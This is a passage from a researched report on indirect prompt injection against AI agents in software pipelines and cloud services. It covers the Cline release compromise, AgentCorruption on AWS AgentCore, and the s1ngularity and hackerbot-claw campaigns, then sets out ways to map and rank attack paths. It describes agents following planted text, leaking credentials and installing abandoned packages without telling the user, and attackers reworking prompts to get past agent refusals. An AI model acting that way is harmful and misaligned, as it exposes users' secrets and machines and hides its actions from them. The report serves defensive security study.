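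The credentials in Cline's nightly release job could also publish the production version, which most people use, so separating the two release jobs gave less protection than it appeared to. Of the two jobs, only the nightly one loaded anything from the cache, and it had its own copies of the credentials. But the two marketplaces for editor extensions, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and the open alternative OpenVSX, tie a publishing token to the publisher rather than to one extension, and the same publisher released Cline's nightly and production extensions. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline published both versions of its command-line program as the same package.

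The attack required only one mistake from the model, which was installing the package. In every later step, ordinary software worked as designed. GitHub's cache discarded old entries, the release job loaded its packages, and the registries accepted valid tokens.

### The package of 17 February

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a developer a week later, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and tried the company's security address again on 7 February. Cline still had not fixed the problem when he published his findings on 9 February. According to Bargury's timeline, it merged a fix about half an hour later. Cline removed the agents that reviewed issues and pull requests, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache, and believed it had replaced its credentials.

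The next day someone emailed Khan anonymously and claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which answered on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. Cline also said it had checked all the releases from 21 December to 9 February, including 41 versions on npm, and found no unauthorised ones. This was good evidence that nobody had yet published a false release, but it did not show whether anybody still could.

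On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used one of those credentials to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. Cline then told Khan that it had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February and left the exposed one active. It released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and seven minutes later marked 2.3.0 as one to avoid. The unauthorised package was live for about eight hours.

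SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026), from a company that sells protection against malicious packages, compared the package with the previous version. Only the file that describes the package had changed, with a new version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the same machine. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and SafeDep found no credential theft or back door. It concluded that the publisher was probably demonstrating that the attack could work.

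But the payload was harmless only because the publisher chose a harmless one. The added instruction ran with the permissions of whoever installed Cline, and could just as easily have fetched a credential stealer. Bargury rightly criticises Cline for rating the incident as low severity. Like the medium rating for the Amazon Q release, that rating doesn't account for the access that made the attack possible.

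Neither Cline's letters to Khan nor SafeDep's account gives the number of machines that installed the package. It must be far smaller than the five million installations Cline had recently celebrated, because only people and build systems that installed or updated the command-line program from npm during those eight hours could have received the package. The release did not reach users of the editor extension.

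### How the publishing token was stolen

Cline has confirmed which token the publisher used, but how the thief obtained it is less certain. Khan had been watching Cline's public job records since his report. Between 31 January and 3 February, he saw nightly release jobs fail without any output at a clean-up step that almost never fails. His own cache-poisoning tool leaves this trace when it malfunctions. He concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, possibly with that tool. He called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it.

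Bargury used Raptor, a security research tool built on Claude Code, to recover a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account with a name imitating one of GitHub's own had copied Cline's repository at 03:39 UTC on 28 January and opened the issue twelve minutes later. The issue's title closely followed the wording of Khan's tests and pointed to a package in the account's copy of the project. The issue was closed five minutes later under the new title "user error". The account kept opening and closing test issues until 31 January.

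All this happened almost two weeks before Khan published on 9 February. The attacker seems to have got the idea from Khan's test issues instead. Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test copy was public, so anyone following his activity on GitHub could have read the issues. Khan's publication ended the exposure through the sorting agent, which Cline had left running for 39 days after his first report.

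Bargury attributes both the theft and the false release to this account with high confidence. The archive preserved the issue and its timestamp, which is strong evidence for the attempt, but the evidence for the theft is more circumstantial. The account had deleted the program that its package was supposed to fetch, and Bargury could not recover it. He found an address for receiving data in the account's other work, but no record of Cline's token arriving there.

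His date for the theft, 03:51 UTC on 28 January, also needs correcting. That is when the issue was opened, but the sorting job had no publishing token to steal, and that night's release job would normally have started almost two hours earlier. If the thief got the token through the cache, the theft can't have happened before the next nightly run. The failures Khan noticed began only on 31 January.

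SafeDep says that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. But most likely, the issue led the agent to run the attacker's package, the package poisoned the cache, and a later release job exposed the token. The timing, the failed jobs and the anonymous email of 10 February all fit this account. Records of the sorting agent's runs on 28 January could show whether the first step happened, and records of the nightly jobs' outgoing connections could do the same for the last. Even together, these records would not prove that the same person stole the token and used it on 17 February.

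Bargury thinks the person behind the account was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws for rewards. The same account had tried a different kind of attack on a test project at the software company New Relic the day before. A bounty hunter might well use a harmless payload, but Bargury's theory would not explain why the person published to Cline's real users instead of reporting the token.

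After the incident, Cline moved its npm publishing to OpenID Connect (OIDC), where the pipeline proves its identity for each release and receives a credential that soon expires. Under this system, a token stolen around the end of January would have been useless by 17 February. Short-lived credentials would not have stopped an attacker whose code was already running inside the release job, because that code could have published during the same run. Removing the cache from the job closed the route the code used to get in.

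### Stealing a secret without running a program

In the Cline case, the attacker alternated between running code and stealing credentials. They had to run code in the sorting job to reach the cache, then in the release job to steal the token, which let them run code on users' machines. An agent in a pipeline can also leak a secret without running the attacker's code. If it can read a credential and post a comment, planted text may persuade it to post the credential in a comment, so the attack needs only the first three links.

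Microsoft's finding about Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, mentioned earlier, concerned exposed secrets of this kind. Whether such a leak leads to code execution depends on what the secret gives access to. An attacker can use a stolen key for a paid model to run up a bill, but a token with permission to change the project's code or publish a package lets them run programs on other people's machines without further help from the agent.

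Cline's maintainers chose an unusually permissive setup, but other projects have reason for concern too. Comment and Control, an attack published in April 2026, reached agents from three vendors through text on GitHub. A permission flaw in Anthropic's GitHub action became public in June 2026. Even a carefully configured agent therefore depends on the vendor's software to enforce its configuration.

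Many maintainers copy the vendor's reference configuration, a sample file that shows how to set up the agent, and adjust a few lines. An August 2026 study examined the reference configurations of three vendors and counted public repositories that had copied them. A weakness in a sample ends up in every project that uses it. If the vendor later corrects the sample, the copies don't change until each project's maintainers notice.

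### One role for every agent

Cloud platforms have a similar problem with permissions. On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, published AgentCorruption, an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers run their agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how a conversation with one public agent could give an attacker access to all the other AgentCore agents in the same account and region (a geographical area in which AWS groups its data centres).

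AgentCore keeps agents apart by running each one in its own small virtual machine. An agent still has to use other AWS services, for example to store conversation memory. AWS therefore gives it a role, which is a named set of permissions, and a service inside the virtual machine issues temporary credentials for that role to any program that requests them.

The researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. An agent with a command-line tool did the same. Cornelißen gives no success rate, and a better-trained model or one with stricter standing instructions might have refused. The attacker was the person talking to the agent, so this was not indirect prompt injection. Text planted in a document could contain the same request, but the researchers did not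 test that.

So far the attack had taken credentials but had not run any code. Those credentials also worked outside AWS's platform, so the researchers could continue from their own computer without the agent. The damage they could do from there depended on the role's permissions.

The default role gave each agent access to AgentCore resources throughout the region, not just its own. The researchers used it to list the other agents and download each one's packaged software, including source code. They could also call internal agents that the company had never meant to make public, read users' private conversations, and retrieve the keys that agents used for outside services. The isolation between the virtual machines never failed, but it didn't protect the agents' code, conversations and keys because these were also stored in places that the role could reach.

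The researchers could also write to the other agents' long-term memory. They added instructions for an agent to fetch a web page they controlled before every answer and follow the directions on it. Stolen AWS credentials of this kind expire within hours, but a memory entry stays until someone removes it. The attacker can keep changing the directions on the page while users still talk to what looks like the same company agent.

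This memory works like any other connected system that an attacker can write to, except that the agent reads it as its own record. An attacker who poisons it has completed the first step of a new attack on each agent that uses it. If one of those agents can run commands, the attack may end in code execution, although Cornelißen does not report that Zenity achieved this.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, traced the same broad permissions to AgentCore's starter toolkit, which automatically creates a role when a developer deploys an agent. Unit 42 warned that an attacker could use that role to read other agents' conversations. *AgentCore or AgentSore*, from the security firm Mitigant, reproduces the problem with two agents in one account, a malicious one with the toolkit's role and its victim. Mitigant calls the weakness cross-agent privilege escalation, meaning that one agent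 gains access intended for another, and describes four attack paths that use it.

### AWS's answer

Zenity reported the credential access to AWS on 25 December 2025 and the role's broad permissions on 12 January 2026. In February AWS switched AgentCore to a stricter version of the credential service, which requires an extra step before it issues credentials. This made the first part of the attack harder, but an attacker could presumably still get an agent with a command line to perform the extra step. In April AWS closed the first report as "informative", a label for findings that a company does not consider vulnerabilities.

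The default role itself was unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June, more than five months after reporting it. By 29 September AWS had narrowed the role considerably, so an agent using it could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's secrets store. Zenity doesn't know when in those three months the change took effect.

AWS disputes that there was a flaw and told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". This is correct in a narrow sense, because the credential service gave an agent the credentials for its role, and the role granted the permissions written in it. Companies could have written a narrower role, which Cornelißen points out would have limited the damage to a single agent. He also says that only the first step was new, since cloud teams have known for years what happens when someone steals the credentials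 of an overly broad role.

But people who know least about roles are the most likely to accept a default, and a starter toolkit is made for them. According to Mitigant, AWS now states in its documentation that automatically created roles are for development and testing, and it advises users to move from the toolkit to a newer tool. Mitigant warns that companies that missed this when they deployed their agents may still be exposed. AWS's decision to narrow the role suggests that agents could work without the permissions it removed.

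These accounts mention no victims, so AgentCorruption shows what an attacker could have done with one poorly secured public agent and an unchanged default. In the Cline case, by contrast, a false release ended up on users' machines.

### What a shared resource does to the risk

In both cases, a low-value job and a high-value job trusted the same shared resource, and the attacker went in through whichever job was easier to reach. At Cline, the job that sorted issues and the job that published releases trusted the same cache, and the nightly and production versions accepted the same publishing credentials. On AgentCore, a public chat agent and a confidential internal one had permission to use the same memory, software store and secrets.

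A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a company runs 20 agents, and that each has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of letting an attacker take its credentials. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the agents as independent. If every agent has its own narrow role, the attacker gains 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 agents a year on average. If they all share a broad role, one success opens all 20. The chance of at least one success is:

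1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

The company then loses an average of 20 × 0.18, or about 3.6, agents a year, 18 times as many. Its most confidential agent now has an 18 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, even if nobody outside can talk to it. Making that agent more resistant would hardly change the figure, because an attacker can reach it through any of the other 19.

In practice, some agents will be more exposed than others. If one public-facing agent has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised and the other 19 are internal and have almost none, the shared role gives every agent a risk of about 10 per cent. Protecting the public agent would reduce the risk to the others. Removing its access would too, and would still protect them after the public agent had been compromised.

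Companies that assess their agents one at a time will tend to miss this, as with Sentry's Seer. Cline's sorting agent looked low-risk on its own because it read issues, wrote comments and held no publishing credentials. Companies would do better to start from the valuable job and check what it loads, whose credentials it accepts and who else can change either.

Some of those connections are easier to find than others. A reviewer who read AgentCore's default role could see that its permissions covered the whole region. Cline's cache was harder to spot because a sorting job can write to it even if its configuration doesn't mention caching. The connection came from GitHub's rules for main-branch jobs, so a reviewer who didn't know those rules could have read the sorting job's whole file and found nothing about releases.

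## How much of this has happened in real attacks?

Attackers have stolen credentials and published malicious software in several incidents that involved AI agents, but in most of them the attacker got code running by some means other than the agent. The false Cline release comes closest to a real case of the full attack, from planted text, through an agent, to code on users' machines, but investigators inferred its early steps from indirect evidence.

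### Four grades of evidence

Published cases range from experiments on a researcher's own laptop to thefts from more than a thousand people. They fall into four grades.

| Grade | Examples | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | CurXecute, AgentRedBench, AgentCorruption | The attack can work on the software and models tested |
| Researchers' test on live organisations | Tenet's false error reports | The attack works on systems that companies really use |
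| Hostile text found in the wild | The instruction file in a Downloads folder, the forged Sentry issue sent to Nutrient | Somebody has written such text and put it where an agent could read it |
| Confirmed incident with victims | s1ngularity, the Trivy takeover, the Cline release | People who had agreed to nothing came to harm |

Almost everything known about why models follow planted text comes from laboratory research, as do nearly all published success rates. Tenet's 85 per cent success rate is the main exception, so the claim that ordinary company setups are vulnerable depends heavily on one vendor's tests.

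A hostile text found in the wild proves that someone intended an attack, but not that the attack worked. For example, David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the code from the instruction file in the Downloads folder never ran on the customer's machine. Even when an incident has victims, as in the Cline case, the evidence may be much stronger for some steps of the attack than for others.

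### Planted text on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common planted instructions are on web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as different ways of telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight in every million pages and one in every 87,000 hosts.

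Website operators wrote 81 per cent of these injections themselves. Only 220, or 1.8 per cent, were in users' comments and posts, which are the closest equivalent on the open web to a stranger writing into someone else's connected system.

To study what the injections were for, the researchers added examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. The numbers below add up to more than that because some injections had more than one aim.

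| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted content from reuse | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Only 157 injections, about 1 per cent, contained commands, and they appeared on 24 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues classify them as disruption because their examples would delete files or database tables. These are the injections that could lead to code execution, but only if the agent reading them had a command line or direct access to a database. Most of the planted text on the web comes from a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages.

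In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts meant to make them reveal local data and their operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts to counter abuse of its service, but an agent that complied would still have disclosed its user's data.

The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, showing each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8 per cent of runs. None of the models had tools, so the test measured whether planted text could change a summary, not whether it could make an agent run a program.

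The number of injections is higher than the study found, because a search for known phrases misses any text that avoids them. It could easily miss Tenet's forged error report, for example. Common Crawl also doesn't reach private chat channels, mailboxes or company issue trackers, so the study provides very little evidence about the systems that agents at work read most. The number may also have grown since October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

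### Check Point's fivefold rise

The security company Check Point reports a much larger increase. Its promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), has the heading "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". The research behind the heading, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), supports a narrower claim, that detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of the prompts the company observed.

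Check Point Research links this increase to indirect injection because long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive through content or target agents. That is a reasonable guess, and the company's press release presents it as one, calling the increase "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine, but the promotional page presents it as the finding.

A detection means only that Check Point's software classified a prompt as malicious. The text may have come from the user rather than an outside source, and the model may have ignored it. The total can also rise for reasons unrelated to attackers, such as an update to the detector or new customers whose agents send longer prompts.

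At rates this low, false alarms could make up most of the flagged prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is a real attack, and that the detector catches every attack but also flags 0.9 per cent of harmless prompts. It would then flag about 1 per cent of all prompts, and nine out of ten of those would be harmless. These numbers are invented, but without the detector's real error rate, nobody can tell how much of the fivefold rise consists of attacks.

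### s1ngularity: code first, agent second

Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm. *S1ngularity*, by Strumpflohner, gives the Nx maker's account of how they did it. A job in Nx's build pipeline checked the titles of proposed code changes and inserted each title into a command without cleaning it. The attackers put commands in a title and used them to get a token with permission to change the project's code. With the token, they ran the publishing job with their own script, which stole the npm credential.

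This was command injection in a build pipeline, and no AI model took part. The malicious packages were live for about four hours. During installation, a script in them searched the developer's machine for credentials and checked whether any AI coding agents were installed. *The s1ngularity attack* (Winterford, 2025) names the agents as Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If the script found one, it told the agent to search the machine and list files likely to contain secrets.

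The attackers went through at least four versions of this prompt while the attack was under way, partly to get past the agents' safeguards. Results varied, and some agents refused. (Winterford dates the attack to mid-September and says that it began with phishing, but Nx investigated its own pipeline and is the better source on both points.)

TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports that the Nx malware posted what it stole in more than 1,400 public GitHub repositories, where anyone could copy it. Two days later, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to log in to victims' accounts and make private repositories public.

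The attackers in this case used the agents as tools after their own code was already running with the developer's permissions. That code could have searched the files itself. An agent may have searched places that a fixed list would miss, but none of these accounts separates the secrets that agents found from those that the script found without them. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls it the first documented malware to use AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft. The attack is strong evidence that criminals find a victim's agents useful once they are inside, but not that they get in through text in a connected system.

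### hackerbot-claw

In late February 2026 a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the build pipelines of public projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), a security advisory for open-source developers, rated the campaign high severity on 1 March. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, identified seven targets.

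| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Trivy, a security scanner | Code ran and the attacker took over the project |
| awesome-go, a directory of software | Code ran and sent out an access token |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | Code ran |
| A scanner made by Datadog | Code ran but exposed no important secrets |
| A Microsoft AI project | Code probably ran |
| RustPython, a version of the Python language | An initial command ran but failed to fetch the main program |
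| ambient-code, a software platform | An AI reviewer refused the planted instructions |

Sharma lists code execution at Datadog as likely, and Datadog later confirmed it in *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper). That makes four confirmed cases, one probable and one partial. In all six, the pipeline either ran code from a stranger's proposed change or inserted a file or branch name into a command. Nx had made the same sort of mistakes. None of the six attacks relied on an AI model on the victim's side.

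The attacker targeted AI agents at two organisations. At ambient-code, it replaced the instruction file that Claude Code loaded before reviewing a change. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, recognised the attack and a subtler version submitted twelve minutes later. At Datadog, the attacker opened two issues containing instructions for an agent that assigns issues to teams, and the agent refused both times.

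Sharma's conclusion that Claude's detection was the only defence that held overstates the model's role. The reviewer at ambient-code had no permission to change files, so a fooled model could not have carried out most of the instructions. At Datadog, repository rules kept the attacker from altering the main code even after the attacker's program had run. Four refusals are also a small sample. A model that followed such instructions half the time would still refuse four times in a row about one time in 16.

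Later in the campaign, the attacker tried to use AI agents as tools. The token stolen from Trivy's pipeline worked across the whole organisation, and the attacker used it to delete 97 releases and publish a tampered Trivy extension for code editors. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, reports that the extension tried to start five coding agents in the background with their approval prompts turned off. It told them to collect credentials and send them out, and presented this as a legal duty. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, confirms that the code was meant to steal data through local agents.

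As in the Nx case, the attacker's code ran first and then tried to use the agents. It is less clear whether the agents did what the attacker wanted. A later version of the extension instructed agents to put the stolen data in a GitHub repository with a particular name, but Cohen found no public repository with that name.

The takeover had consequences that did not depend on agents. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner and redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code. Projects that relied on those labels would have run the malicious code in their own pipelines.

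So agents were both targets and tools in this campaign, and one probably also helped to carry out the attacks. It is uncertain how independently that agent worked. Cohen notes that one copied project was first changed only 11 seconds after the copy was made, which suggests automation. But the choice of targets and several manually started jobs suggest a person was involved, and Cohen thinks a human made the decisions and a language model carried them out. The claim that the model was Opus 4.5 comes from the attacker's own profile.

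### Thirty-six notable cases

Brodt and colleagues coded 36 studies and incidents, dated from February 2023 to January 2026, by how far each attack got through a seven-stage "promptware kill chain". The attacker gets text into the model's context, overcomes the model's refusals, explores what the system can reach, makes the compromise last, sets up remote control, spreads to other systems or users, and achieves a final goal such as theft.

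The paper gives different totals for attacks that went through four or more stages. Its abstract gives at least 21. Its introduction gives 15, but that counts only attacks from 2025 and January 2026. Its tables show 13 attacks with four stages and 9 with five, for a total of 22. No attack went through more than five stages.

In 33 of the 36 cases, the attack includes the same three basic stages: getting in, overcoming refusals and achieving the goal. Brodt and colleagues count text as lasting if it stays in a mailbox or document until the system retrieves it again, so an attack by email can reach a fourth stage simply because nobody deleted the email.

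Only five of the 36 list remote code execution as the outcome, and all five are researchers' demonstrations, including CurXecute and the GitHub Copilot flaw. The paper's first case of real financial loss is Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, somebody talked it into paying out $47,000. Freysa's makers had set up a public contest to see whether anyone could do this, and the winner typed to the agent directly.

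The 22 cases are 61 per cent of the collection, but this figure can't be taken as the share of real attacks that get that far. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and an attack usually becomes prominent because it worked or did something new. For example, if attackers made 10,000 attempts, 22 reached a fourth stage, and people wrote up those 22 and 14 of the others, the rate would be 61 per cent among published cases but 0.22 per cent among all attempts.

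The same problem affects the trend in the share of cases with four or more stages, which rose from 7 of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in the later period. Attackers may have become more capable, but researchers also turned to coding agents and office assistants, which have more tools and more places to store text than the chatbots of 2023. A demonstration on such a system can reach more stages even if no criminal has tried the attack.

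A collection like this can also leave out successful attacks. A company may never notice that an agent leaked a password, or may notice and keep quiet. To estimate how often attacks succeed, researchers would have to choose companies without regard to whether they had been attacked, then count how many of their agents read hostile text and record what happened next.

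## Which integration points deserve the most scrutiny?

Before deciding which systems to examine first, a company can draw them as points joined by arrows. It can use this diagram to find many indirect routes to code execution, like those through Cline's sorting job and Sentry's Seer.

### Drawing the paths

The drawing needs a point for every group of people, system, agent and machine, and three kinds of arrow:

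- "Can write to" leads from a person or program to a system where it can place text or files.
- "Is read by" leads from a system to an agent that receives its content.
- "Can run code on" leads from an agent or another program to a machine.

An integration is urgent if a path leads from an outsider, through that integration, to code execution.

The arrows cover the first, second and fourth links of an attack. The third link, the model's decision to act on what it reads, has no arrow because the drawing is based on the assumption that an agent might follow any text that reaches it. That assumption is pessimistic for the best current models, but published attack success rates range from zero to more than 90 per cent, depending on the model, the setting and the wording, and they change with every new model. Permissions are easier to check because questions such as whether a stranger can file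 an issue have a yes-or-no answer.

Security specialists used drawings like this, called attack graphs, for ordinary networks long before AI agents existed. MulVAL, a tool introduced in 2005, uses logical rules about what attackers can do to work out which attacks are possible on a particular network. *ATAG* (2025) adds rules for applications built on AI agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a related graph in which an arrow means that one party may "access or influence" another. For example, an arrow runs from a user to her own calendar but not to a colleague's. When tracing planted text, it helps to separate access from influence, because an attacker who can only read a wiki can't put instructions in it.

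An attack graph shows only the attacks that its rules describe. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) found that MulVAL's rules covered less than a quarter of the techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and concluded that MulVAL was not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk. A graph drawn by hand is also limited, because it shows only the attacks its author thought of.

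The Puppeteer MCP server lets an agent control a web browser, so a developer would probably draw it as something the agent reads from and leave out the arrow for running code. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found a flaw that lets planted text use the server to start any program on the machine. Approving web browsing therefore also allows commands to run. Nobody has seen attackers use this, but the maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and won't fix the flaw. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* cites the MCP specification's own warning that the protocol can create "arbitrary data access and code execution paths". It is safer to draw a code arrow from every connector and remove it only after someone has checked that the connector can't run code.

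### One agent and four systems

Suppose that a company has one coding agent with a shell, running on a developer's laptop. The agent reads an error monitor, the public issue tracker, the team's chat and an internal wiki. Anyone can write to the first two, while only employees can write to the chat and the wiki. Outsiders then have two paths:

- outsider → error monitor → agent → laptop
- outsider → public issues → agent → laptop

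Both paths end with the arrow from the agent to the laptop, so removing the shell cuts both. The company also has to remove any other way for the agent to cause code to run there. An agent that can still edit a build script or a connector's settings can get another program to run the attacker's code, as CurXecute showed. This example assumes that the agent can afterwards only propose changes, and that a programmer reads them before running anything.

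The company may want to keep the agent's shell, because the agent can't run tests without it. The company then has to either cut the agent's read access to error records and public issues, or split the agent in two, so that one agent reads the outside text without a shell and the other has the shell but reads only the chat and the wiki. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies, recommends separating agents by function in this way, with strict boundaries on what one hands to another.

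The information passed between the two agents matters as much as the split itself. If the first agent writes a summary of each bug for the second agent to use in fixing it, that summary can carry an attacker's instructions and reopen both paths, much as Seer's analysis carried a false fix to Cursor. The first agent could instead choose a category from a fixed list, which leaves no room for an attacker's instructions but tells the second agent much less about the bug.

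Now suppose that an attacker steals an employee's chat account. The attacker can write to the chat, which creates a third path:

- outsider → chat → agent → laptop

| What the company did before the theft | Paths before | Paths after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 |
| Removed the shell | 0 | 0 |
| Cut the two reading arrows | 0 | 1 |
| Split the agent | 0 | 1 |

If the stolen login also opens the wiki, every row except the second gains one more path. Cutting reading arrows protects the laptop only from the writers the company considered when it made the drawing, while removing the shell also protects it from writers nobody anticipated, such as this thief.

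Drawing the paths by hand works for one agent and four systems, but inside a large agent, software can trace some of them. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds a graph from an agent's source code and settings, and marks weaknesses and built-in protections on it. The tool then looks for paths from where outside input enters to operations that could do harm, and tries them on the running agent. On five popular open-source agents, including Cline, it proposed an average of 14 paths per agent and confirmed an average of 8.8 vulnerabilities. An audit took about 40 minutes.

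A path therefore justifies a test but doesn't prove that an attack works. The unconfirmed paths probably include both false alarms and real weaknesses that AgentLens failed to trigger. Testing still makes a difference. On Langflow, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while the researchers could confirm none from Agent Audit, a tool that analyses code without running it.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes some tools that follow data through an agent's code, and another, Agent-BOM, that adds information from the agent's actual runs. AgentLens works from an agent's source code, which doesn't list who has an account in the company's chat, so a company using it would still have to add that information itself.

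### Ordering the urgent paths

A large company may find dozens of paths from outsiders to code execution. Four questions help to put them in order.

1. Who can write to the system? Strangers come first, then ordinary members, then people who would have to steal an account.
2. Does the agent run unattended? A run that an outsider's message can start comes before one that waits for a user.
3. Which credentials can the code reach? A publishing token comes before a key for a paid model.
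4. What does the machine share with others, such as a cache or a role?

The first two affect how easily an attack succeeds, and the others affect how much damage it does. Cline's sorting job did well only on the third. A developer's laptop with an agent that reads Sentry has almost the opposite profile. It shares little and usually has someone sitting at it, but it often holds cloud keys.

The table applies these questions to typical setups and puts each type of integration in one of three groups. The order within a group is not significant.

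| Type of integration | When to examine it | Reason | Evidence on code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public issue trackers | First | Anyone can write, and a new issue may start an unattended run in a build pipeline | Good, including one real false release, though investigators inferred its early steps |
| Error monitors and logs | First | Anyone can submit text, and the agents that read it often have a shell for fixing code | Moderate: tests on live organisations, nearly all by one vendor |
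| Package and plug-in registries | First | Anyone can publish, and installing a package often runs the publisher's code | Strong for malicious packages in general, weaker for agents that choose them |
| Connector servers | First | The operator controls every response, and a local server is itself a program on the machine | Moderate: real malicious servers, but no count of victims |
| Email and calendars | Second, or first if the agent can run code | Anyone can write, but many assistants have no shell | Thin: most known cases end in leaked data |
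| Chat | Second | Writing takes membership or a stolen account, but posts carry a colleague's name | Thin: mainly the CurXecute demonstration |
| Cloud roles | Second, or first if a public agent has a broad role | One stolen role can open many agents | Thin: demonstrations with no known victims |
| Documents and wikis | Third | Few outsiders can write, but a changed page can mislead agents for months | Very thin |

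A company's setup can raise or lower the priority of any of these. An issue tracker drops out of the urgent group if the agent reading it has no direct or indirect way to cause code execution. An internal wiki belongs in the first group if an unattended release job follows its instructions.

Public issue trackers also deserve more scrutiny when the agent's access is too wide. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of GitHub's MCP server may grant it access to all their code, public and private. A compromised tool can then copy text from a private project into a public one. That is theft rather than code execution, but the same access may include permission to change code that a build pipeline will run.

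Registries are in the first group partly because other attacks pass through them. Both Tenet's false error report and the planted issue title at Cline led the agent to install a package, so a company that lets agents install only approved packages blocks both attacks. An attack can also start at a registry. The NSA describes software that looks up tools by name in public registries or local modules, where an attacker can publish a tool under a trusted tool's name. If the software loads the wrong copy, the attacker's code runs without any planted text.

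### Connectors that nobody listed

Agents can add integration points themselves. When a developer asks a coding agent to connect to GitHub, the agent has to choose a package. Glow Labs examined real sessions in which agents installed or suggested MCP servers abandoned by their maintainers. In 98 per cent of those sessions, the server's name seems to have come from the model's training data and not from the user. In one session, the agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

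Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent had chosen an abandoned server, so the 98 per cent does not measure how often agents choose one. Zorz reports more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, though the number of machines must be much smaller. An abandoned server with a known flaw is still a risk on a machine where an agent reads strangers' text.

The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of MCP servers and scanning the network for unauthorised ones. A scan will miss the many local servers that communicate only with the agent on the same laptop. The abandoned packages also don't appear in a project's list of dependencies, because the agent's application downloads and starts them directly. To find them, a company has to check the agent's settings on each machine.

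Where a connector runs also involves a trade-off. The NSA prefers a local server for private data, since less data then leaves the company. But a local server runs its code on the user's own machine instead of the supplier's. The NSA therefore recommends putting tools in a sandbox and denying them access to any files and networks they don't need. Without these limits, moving a connector from the supplier's machines to a laptop may protect the data but increase the risk of code execution.

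### Where evidence is thin

Email is the clearest case of wide access with little evidence of code execution. The six agencies describe a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware, but the example is hypothetical. Published attacks on mail and calendar assistants usually extract data. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. Claude for Chrome accepted simulated clicks as real ones.

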